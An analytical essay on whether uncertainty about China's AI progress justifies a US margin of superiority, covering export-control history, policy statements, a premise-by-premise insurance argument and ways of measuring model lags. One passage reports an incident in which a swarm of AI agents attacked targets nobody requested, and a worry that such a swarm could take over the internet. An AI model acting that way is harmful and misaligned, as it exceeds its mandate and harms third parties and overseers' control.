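# Worst-case planning and safety margins as a reason to seek superiority in AI

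## What a margin of superiority is and how it became a goal for AI

In the competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI), a margin of superiority is the amount by which a state aims to stay ahead of its best estimate of a rival's capabilities, in case that estimate is too low. Some strategists argue that the United States needs such a margin over China because nobody in Washington can be certain what Chinese laboratories have built or will build next, and finding out too late could be very damaging. American planners made much the same argument about Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War, and people buy insurance for similar reasons.

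### Planning for the likely case and for the bad one

Suppose the drive to an airport takes 45 minutes on most days and 90 on a bad one. A traveller who plans for the most likely estimate, meaning the best single guess of how long the drive will take, leaves 45 minutes before check-in closes and misses the flight on bad days. A traveller who plans for the worst plausible case leaves 90 minutes before. A collapsed bridge could stretch the drive to five hours, but the traveller has no reason to expect one and ignores it. The worst plausible case is the most dangerous situation that a planner cannot reasonably rule out, given the evidence. People will disagree about which situation that is.

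As a result, the careful traveller spends 45 idle minutes in the departure hall on most days. Economists would call that overinsurance, which means protecting against a threat that turns out smaller than feared. One wasted wait doesn't show that leaving early was a mistake, since missing a flight may be far worse than waiting. But routinely leaving five hours early probably is a mistake.

The example makes the state planner's position look better than it is, for two reasons. The traveller has made the drive many times and knows roughly how often it goes badly, whereas no government has a record of past AI races. A rival government may also well react to the precaution, while traffic does not get worse because somebody left home early.

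### Lead, parity and margin

A lead is how far one side is actually ahead. Analysts usually give it as the number of months the other side needs to reach the same capability. Parity means that neither side has a significant lead. Both terms describe the actual situation, whether or not anyone has measured it correctly. A margin of superiority, by contrast, is a lead that one side aims for, based on an estimate of how the two sides compare.

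In a hypothetical case, American analysts estimate that the best Chinese models are six months behind, but their evidence is too thin to reasonably rule out an unannounced Chinese system two months ahead of anything American. The worst plausible case is therefore eight months worse for the United States than the most likely one. The United States would need an estimated lead of at least eight months to be confident of at least parity, so its six-month lead is two months too short. In general, if E is the largest error that analysts cannot reasonably rule out, a state needs an estimated lead of at least E to be confident that it is not behind.

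If the government also wanted to be three months ahead even in the worst plausible case, it would have to aim for E + 3, or eleven months. Only eight of those months would insure against error. The other three would be an advantage the government wants for its own sake, which needs a separate justification. Better intelligence about the rival lowers E, so it reduces the margin a state needs without anyone building a better model.

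### The technology and the two states

The capability at issue is mostly that of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train them on very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few firms can make those chips or the machines that produce them. A government can therefore widen a lead either by helping its own developers go faster or by slowing the rival's developers by keeping chips from them.

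Export controls serve the second purpose. They are legal limits on selling goods abroad, and in AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and chipmaking machines. *Export Controls* (2002), a report on China's chip industry by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, describes how the American system works. The Commerce Department keeps a list of "dual-use" items (about 2,400 at the time), which have both civilian and military uses. A firm needs a licence to sell a listed item to a sensitive destination, and officials from Commerce, Defense, State and other departments review the application.

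Discussions of AI superiority usually focus on the United States and China because their companies build most of the frontier models and each government treats the other as its chief military rival. The US government is open about seeking an advantage over China. Axios (2025) described the administration's July 2025 AI plan as focused on beating China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, with comments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, places a 2026 presidential memorandum within an agenda to maintain American technological dominance over China. The reasoning for a margin applies equally to the Chinese government, which also has to guess what American laboratories have not released.

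### From two generations to "as large of a lead as possible"

For years the United States aimed for a specific margin over China in chipmaking. GAO found in 2002 that officials in practice tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best chipmaking. A generation is one step down in the size of the components on a chip, for instance from 0.35 to 0.25 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Smaller components make a chip more powerful because more of them fit on it. Under this rule, later called a "sliding scale", the level of technology that firms could sell to China rose as the best chips improved, so the intended gap stayed the same.

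The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State told GAO that their policy did not aim to keep China two generations behind, and the regulations contained no figure. GAO stood by its finding. The under secretary for export administration had described the practice in March 2001 and confirmed it to GAO after he left office. The Commerce Department also mentioned a two-generation limit on certain exports in its comments to GAO when it objected.

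No one had shown why the margin should be two generations, either. GAO found that the government had not completed a study since 1987 of whether China could buy the same equipment elsewhere, and had never studied the cumulative effect of these exports on national security. China could buy elsewhere. Of the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body that coordinates export controls, only the United States was concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. European, Japanese and American chipmakers had also gone into China, mostly through joint ventures or plants of their own. GAO estimated that the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less, which was about one generation rather than the two set as the margin. In a later update, GAO still put the gap at one generation.

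In a September 2022 speech published by the White House, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the old approach of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" belonged to a different strategic environment. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies.

His examples were advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips, not AI models. Elsewhere in the speech, he included AI in a family of computing technologies in which he called leadership a national security imperative. Developers train AI on such chips, so his point about chips bears closely on AI. But a rival with worse chips can use more of them, or get more out of each, so a long lead in chips need not produce an equally long lead in models.

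Sullivan based his argument on how much depends on these chips and did not mention the chance that Washington might be underestimating China. This argument differs from the one about insurance. A margin that insures against error can stop growing once it covers the largest plausible error, but if every extra month of lead is worth having because the technology is foundational, only cost will limit the margin. The two arguments can be combined, since an official who cannot tell how large a lead would be safe might reasonably ask for the largest he can get, but Sullivan didn't make that case in the speech.

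In practice, the drawbacks of seeking a larger lead did set a limit. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview for the podcast ChinaTalk after Sullivan had left office, Schneider asked what had kept the Biden administration from cutting China off altogether. Sullivan spoke first of retaliation, and pointed to China's heavy response when President Trump later imposed tariffs of 145%. He also wanted to restrict only technology with real strategic importance, and he needed to bring allies and American companies along. The resulting policy was called "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of items. Someone he respected in the technology field had urged a big yard instead, with controls on older chips as well. Washington could also have used its own law to block allied firms from selling China chipmaking machines with American content. It chose to negotiate, and Sullivan accepts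 that China got more machines as a result. He told Schneider, "There's no algorithm for this," and none of the limits he described came from a judgement of how much lead was enough.

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had raised another problem within days of the speech. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he objected that Sullivan had ignored the American technology companies that rely on export revenue, the same companies the country counts on for its next innovations. If Reinsch is right, controls that go too far could shrink the lead they are meant to protect. He also feared that the speech abandoned a long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items". Sullivan later used nearly the same phrase to defend his record, so the practice that followed evidently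 differed from the speech.

### What current policy asks for

The Trump administration has extended the open-ended wording from chips to AI itself. In his preface to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also compares the contest to the race to the Moon, as Computer Weekly reported. That comparison fits a margin of superiority poorly, because a state that reaches the Moon first, by however little, has won and can stop, whereas a state insuring itself against surprise has to keep its lead for as long as its rival keeps working.

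"Dominance" also has a commercial sense. The government says on its *AI Action Plan* website that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. A country could be dominant in this sense, with the most customers and the most widely used standards, even if its rival's best model were only weeks behind.

The administration takes a milder position in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). It wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". It rejects global domination as an aim for the United States, and promises to stop any other nation from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. A country can dominate a technology without ruling other countries, so the two positions are compatible in principle.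 But if AI becomes as powerful as the administration expects, a large enough lead might make that distinction hard to maintain.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies issued in June, contains the strongest language about adversaries. In it, Trump promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also wants "technical overmatch", a military term for superiority so great that an opponent has no effective answer. The memorandum defines eleven terms, including "robustness" and "chain of command", but not "advantage" or "overmatch". The classified annex that Trump ordered may be more exact. Much of the public text concerns getting commercial models to soldiers and analysts quickly, so he may mean an advantage in using AI as much as in the models themselves.

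In the memorandum, Trump instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies. If that work succeeds, the largest plausible error in US estimates of China's AI will shrink, and so will the margin needed to cover it.

Two months later, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) used more restrained wording. It set a goal of "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military and other national security uses of AI. The White House does not explain the difference. Perhaps it thought a clear lead was too much to promise in a field it calls rapidly evolving. It does acknowledge that there is still significant uncertainty about how and when some fast-moving technologies will affect national security.

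That uncertainty is about the technology, so it would remain even if the United States had complete intelligence about China. An analyst could know exactly how many months ahead a country is and still not know how much advantage that lead gives it. Sullivan made a related point to Schneider, saying that the right policy depends on whether AI is rapidly approaching systems that match or exceed human abilities across the board or is improving more unevenly. He did not think policymakers had worked out how confident they were in either possibility.

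None of these official goals specifies a lead in months or a condition under which the United States would have enough. Some outside government have proposed figures, such as the AI company Anthropic, which has argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Officials justify their goals mostly by how valuable AI will be, and much less by the risk of misjudging China. The insurance argument starts from that risk, so it could provide both a reason for a margin and a way to work out its size. Does uncertainty about a rival justify a margin of superiority, and if so, how large should it be?

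## The insurance argument, premise by premise

Not knowing how far a rival has got is, on its own, only a reason to find out more. It becomes a reason to seek superiority if several other things are true as well, and people who make the argument rarely list them. A full version has six premises:

1. The rival's progress is uncertain, so the state's best estimate could be badly wrong.
2. Underestimating the rival costs far more than overestimating it.
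3. Falling behind may be irreversible.
4. A state can gain a margin of superiority and hold it.
5. The cost of the margin is bearable.
6. Seeking the margin does not much change what the rival does.

If all six premises are true, the state should seek a margin of superiority. The premises don't have to be certain. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that falling behind would be permanent might still give up a good deal to avoid it, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that. But each premise supports a different part of the argument, so what remains of the argument depends on which premise is false.

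### Why a state would want protection

*America Is Winning the AI Race*, a 2025 essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine *The American Mind*, comes close to a pure argument from uncertainty. It says the United States is far ahead, with 40 notable AI models in 2024 to China's 15, nearly 12 times the private investment, and 75% of the world's computing capacity to China's 15%. But it warns that China can hide a great deal. A revised State Secrets Law attaches criminal penalties to much of the information foreign analysts would want, and the authorities have raided the Beijing office of one American firm, Mintz, and questioned staff at another, Bain & Company. The essay argues that China therefore knows more about America than America knows about China, and can surprise it. It concludes that "the only safe margin is a widening one", and calls for a lead big enough to offset any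 "surprise cards" Xi Jinping may hold.

The insurance argument resembles how some American intelligence analysts reasoned about Soviet forces during the Cold War. It depends on the premise that the rival's progress is uncertain, since otherwise there is nothing to insure against. A government that knew exactly where Chinese laboratories stood might still want to be ahead of them, but it would need another reason. Many people have one. Waller, for example, writes in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* that "We can afford no peer competitor in AI", and he could hold that view even with perfect intelligence about China.

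Secrecy justifies a *widening* margin only if the amount that China could be hiding keeps growing. The American Mind essay gives no reason to think it does, but if AI progress is speeding up, six months of secret work will cover more ground next year than it did last year, and a margin that stays the same in months will widen in capability. The essay's own example of a surprise doesn't clearly support the argument from secrecy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model that wiped roughly $590 billion off the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia, but DeepSeek let anyone download the model. The essay calls the company little-known, and investors may have been surprised because they had hardly followed it.

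The estimate could also be wrong in either direction, so the argument needs the premise that underestimating the rival does far more harm than overestimating it. If the two mistakes were equally harmful and equally likely, a planner who added six months to the estimate would be as likely to waste them as to need them, and would do best to plan for the most likely case with no margin. A margin makes sense when one mistake is worse, and its size depends on how much worse and on the rule the planner uses to weigh the two.

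In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest case that underestimating would be worse. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compared this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced lost 292 people and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if progress was fast. The analogy depends entirely on compressing military progress this much, because a few months' lead in models is worth much less if armies still need years to turn inventions into usable weapons.

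Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a more concrete example. In April, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is a plausible account of the harm that falling behind would do. But the premise is a comparison between that harm and the harm of overestimating China, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic gives the second nearly as much attention.

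In this argument, the state has to act in advance because it may never catch up if it falls behind. If it could recover from a surprise within a few months, it could wait to respond and would need protection only against the damage done in the meantime. Aschenbrenner denied that a state could count on recovering, because he expected AI to take over the work of improving AI. Whoever got there first would then pull away, and being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar belief among many American policymakers and think tanks, that the winner will be whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

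Not everyone who wants a lead accepts this. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest instead. *AI Race*, an earlier guest essay for ChinaTalk by Prasad and Welch, distinguishes definite races, such as a marathon, from indefinite ones. It classes AI as indefinite, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could make up lost ground later. Prasad and Welch still want the United States to be ahead at every moment, because Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan if they drew level and did not expect to stay there.

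This is probably the best way to defend the premise. A country can win back a technological lead, but it can't undo a war that started while the lead was gone. But this defence implies that even parity is dangerous, so a state would need a larger margin than the one that makes it confident it isn't behind.

### Whether a margin is worth buying

So far the argument shows only that a state should want some protection. The state could spend the same money on better spies, stronger computer defences or negotiating limits with the rival. To favour a margin over these, it has to believe it can get and keep one.

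Anthropic's reasons for believing this start with computing power, or compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. With more compute, researchers can run more experiments to find better algorithms, and can run more of the AI models that increasingly help build the next ones. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to compound into a lasting lead in AI, and thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

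The lead is smaller than that today, and Anthropic says Chinese companies are narrowing it by smuggling in restricted chips or renting them in data centres abroad. It says they also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a conference in July 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. He said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. If he is right, distillation alone has cut the lead by about half. However, nobody can observe how large the lead would have been without distillation, and Anthropic was asking for action against the practice.

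Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, draws a harsher conclusion. He calls the American lead functionally illusory so long as China could copy much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or learning the secret methods behind them. This matters for the insurance argument because a margin protects against a rival that has quietly made more progress of its own than anyone thought, but does little against one that steals the leader's newest model. The thief draws level whether it was three months behind or thirty. Secure laboratories would insure against theft. Aschenbrenner understood this in 2024 and wanted American laboratories locked down before anything else.

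Leaks also affect both the hope of holding a lead and the fear of never recovering a lost one. If leads compound, the leader can hold its margin and the laggard may never catch up. Neither is true if followers can copy easily, and an American company that fell behind could presumably distil Chinese models too. It would be odd to argue that China stays close by copying but that the United States could never close a gap. The two views are compatible if Chinese laboratories would guard their best models more closely than American ones do, and Anthropic thinks the Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

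Some critics deny that a lasting lead is possible. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. This is a strong objection to the official American goal of unchallenged dominance, but a weaker one to the insurance argument, which requires only a lead of some months.

Even a cautious homeowner won't pay more for insurance than the house is worth. Likewise, a state should settle for a smaller safety margin if the downsides of a larger one are too great. Some of these downsides are familiar from chip controls, including lost sales and Chinese retaliation. AI adds the risk of loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Rushing to stay ahead could make that more likely.

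The size of this risk depends on how the state gets its lead. Anthropic recommends closing the gaps in chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI. The first two would slow Chinese laboratories without requiring American ones to go any faster. The American Mind essay instead calls for American developers to keep "pushing the boundaries" and warns that overregulation would slow them down. A lead gained by slowing the rival reduces safety at home less, but it is also the kind the rival is most likely to resent.

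The last premise is that seeking a margin does not much change what the rival does. A state bases its margin on an estimate of the rival's progress, and that estimate becomes outdated if the rival speeds up in response. The premise allows for some reaction. If China made up one of every three months the United States gained, the United States would still keep two, though each would cost more. If China made up all three, both countries would have spent a lot of money without changing the gap between them.

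The best defence of this premise is that China is already trying as hard as it can. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the United States restricted chip sales, so the restrictions can't have caused them. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to assume that it would face an all-out Chinese effort. That is worst-case planning, and it also removes the worry about provoking China, because a rival already doing all it can cannot be provoked into doing more. But he also expected Chinese leaders to "wake up" to AGI as they watched models improve and American companies spend trillions of dollars on data centres. In that case American progress would help cause the effort he wanted to insure against.

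The American Mind essay undermines the premise more directly. It describes how Chinese teams, cut off from the best chips, learned to get more out of worse ones, and says constraints can be "catalysts for innovation". Anthropic responds to this worry by agreeing that Chinese teams adapted, but argues that their improvements have so far not made up for the missing chips, and that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute.

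### Three jobs for a lead

A lead can be useful for at least three reasons. It can protect against a wrong estimate of the rival, which is its purpose in the insurance argument. It can give a state time to respond, because a state that gets a dangerous capability first can prepare its defences before its rival gets it too. And it can let developers pause to test and repair their systems for safety without being overtaken. Only the first reason is strictly an argument from uncertainty. A government with perfect knowledge of its rival would need no protection against error, but it might still want a year to patch its software or check its models.

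The American Mind essay argues from the need to guard against a wrong estimate. It turns to a different argument only in its last lines, where it calls the contest "civilizational" and counts anything short of dominance as defeat.

Aschenbrenner's case for a lead relied mostly on the other two jobs. In June 2024 he wanted a "healthy lead", "say 2 years", for an American-led alliance of democracies. He rated Chinese models at the time as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. That picture of the race is now out of date, but the structure of his argument has lasted. Developers could "cash in" part of the lead to get safety right, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment. With a lead of only two months, he thought, they would almost certainly race on regardless. A long lead would also buy time to stabilise the situation, and once China could see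 that it was going to lose, Washington could offer it a deal. He didn't derive the two-year figure from the possible error in estimates of China's position, or from anything else.

Anthropic wants democracies to have "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. It gives a narrower example of time to respond as well. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and such repairs help most if they come before an attacker has a similar model. Anthropic also warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would hesitate to require those checks.

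But the paper's case begins with a fear about who will be ahead. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Someone who shares this fear would want democracies to lead even if their estimates were perfect, their software already secure and the models safe. This is a reason to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, but it doesn't establish how large a lead is enough.

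Uncertainty plays only a small part in the paper. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain", but it does not use that uncertainty to justify the 12 to 24 months. In July Chhabra was more confident, saying "We actually do have a pretty good handle on the lead", which someone making the insurance argument would be unlikely to say.

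Anthropic also has money at stake. It sells frontier models, so rules against distillation would protect its products, and limits on Chinese laboratories would hold back its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a $30 trillion market. Chinese state media make the same point more bluntly. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) replies to the May paper, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) criticizes a later essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These outlets have an obvious interest too, and a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Still, someone who doesn't sell the models needs to check Anthropic's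 estimates of how much distillation has harmed the United States.

Amodei's later essays rely more heavily on the argument that a lead leaves room to slow down. Early in 2025 he told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue against AI safety laws on the grounds that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and he was looking for a way to pursue safety and stay ahead. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he wanted to gain that time without giving up the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, he holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

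However, if a state uses months of its lead to make its models safer, those months can't also protect it against having underestimated its rival. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that American analysts could be wrong about China by eight months. A 12-month lead would then leave four months for safety work, and a six-month lead would leave none. Uncertainty about China therefore matters to a plan like Amodei's too, and better intelligence would free up months for safety work. (Game theorists have modelled whether developers with a lead would actually use it this way.) Time to respond is easier to combine with the other uses of a lead, because defenders can repair software while developers keep working.

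In November, Amodei (2026) maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers must slow down enough to be safe. He also wanted to maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. The controls would help make the slowdown feasible by keeping Chinese laboratories from using it to catch up.

### Where critics attack

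Critics mostly dispute three premises: that underestimating the rival is far worse than overestimating it (premise 2), that the burden of a margin is bearable (premise 5), and that seeking a margin does not much change what the rival does (premise 6).

On the harm each of the two mistakes would do, Bauschard accepts that the United States needs strong AI for its defence, but objects that Amodei asserts the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Different countries might lead in model benchmarks, robotics, cyber defence and the use of AI in factories. A country that wants drones also has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units, however well its models score on tests. If a few months' lead in models changes little of this, then underestimating China by a few months does little harm.

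A defender of the argument can fairly reply that insurance requires only a reasonable chance of disaster, not proof. But the same standard then applies to disasters that a race might cause. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. That is hardly more speculative than Chinese military domination, so a planner who insures against one on thin evidence needs a reason to ignore the other.

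The same incident is also relevant to whether the burden is tolerable. Parrack weighs the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing the lead, and concludes that the United States has room to slow down. He thinks its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could give up some of its lead and still keep pace. He adds that rushing may not save time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

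Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues the opposite, that America can't risk slowing down. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* judges that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt America. If that is right, the trade-off between safety and a lead is smaller than either Leavy or Aschenbrenner supposed. That judgement covered the safety measures under discussion in late 2025, though, and the deliberate slowdown Amodei now wants would presumably set America back more.

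The premise that the rival won't react much draws the most fundamental criticism. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. It argues that his hostility towards China helps to create the danger he wants to avoid. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry responded angrily to his September essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. But an angry response doesn't show that China has changed its AI programme because of anything Amodei wrote.

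China could also respond with force. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Prasad and Welch use nearly the same idea to argue *for* a lead, since they fear that Chinese leaders will strike during a brief period of parity. But those leaders would expect parity to be brief because the United States was trying to pull ahead. Their argument works if the United States is already well ahead and stays there, but much less well if it is a few months ahead and trying to extend that lead to two years.

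Critics object much less to the premise that China's progress is uncertain. If Chhabra has a good estimate of the lead, the premise may deserve more of their attention.

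## How well a rival's AI progress can be known

Chhabra's "pretty good handle" on the American lead has to come from an estimate, because nobody can observe the lead directly. Analysts make such estimates by comparing released models' scores on public tests, looking at government testing, counting chips, and drawing on intelligence. In 2026 the published figures ranged from three months to about eight. Much of that spread came from measuring different things, so the standing of released models is less uncertain than the range makes it look. It is much harder to know what the laboratories are holding back, and nobody knows what they will invent next.

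### Public test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. To estimate a lag, an analyst takes one model's score and looks up when a rival model first reached it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this on 3 December for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

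The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Neither model changed over the next 29 days, but the lag grew to 93 days because no one released a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model is released, so two careful analysts can differ by a month just because they measured it at different times.

They can differ by more if they choose different benchmarks. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a trend line in June through the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero on 3 December, the same day as Raschka's calculation, which gave 93 days on another index from the same company. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout.

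Another approach measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure. The length of task that closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of about four months using its own general index.

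All these methods share some weaknesses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different years using a single set. Once most models get nearly everything right, a test no longer distinguishes them, and the weaker models seem to have caught up. Companies can also train their models for well-known tests, or publish only their favorable results.

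### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran into this last problem when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had published, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months before. CAISI (2026) used its own benchmarks and found V4 about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad.

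CAISI combines many such results into one figure using item response theory, a method from exam design, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability rises further above it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then checks when American models reached the same ability. V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

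The "give or take 28" covers statistical noise but not the judgements behind the score. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and different weights could produce a different lag. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a model from another Chinese company matched the overall score of an American model released six months earlier, but matched the cyber skills of one released only four months earlier.

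A model's scores also depend on how testers use it. CAISI used special instructions from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, and the model scored 5–10% lower without them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that the institute's testing probably understates open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance from them. The institute found GLM-5.2 and V4 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills in mid-2026, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute trusts the longer estimate less because it has fewer of those simulations.

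### Chips and secrets

Analysts can count a country's chips to learn what it could build, whatever its companies choose to release. They use chip sales, factory output and customs records to work out the country's share of the world's computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

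Such counts can be badly wrong about what Chinese developers actually use. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports Sullivan's estimate that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access, which are hard to count, bring its effective share closer to 40%. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone. Converting even a perfect count into a lead in months would also require an estimate, like Parrack's, of how much research speeds up with more compute.

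Intelligence agencies can look for what the other methods miss, especially models a laboratory has not announced. They work from intercepted messages, human sources and satellite photographs. Sources may exaggerate, governments may plant false information, and analysts may assume that a Chinese laboratory works the way an American one does. The agencies' judgements usually stay secret, so outsiders can rarely check them or tell how much of Chhabra's confidence, or anyone else's, rests on evidence they have not seen.

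At Harvard in October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead in AI at about six months and attributed it mainly to better chips, but he did not explain how he reached the estimate. He had been out of government for more than a year and a half, so it was probably an informed reading of public evidence rather than a current intelligence estimate. Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, said at the same event that the race was increasingly "neck and neck".

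### Why the figures differ

The same month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model and the best open-weight one on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so they estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

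| Estimate (2026) | Who is behind | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson, October | China | Not stated | About 6 months |
| Epoch, in Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
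| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |

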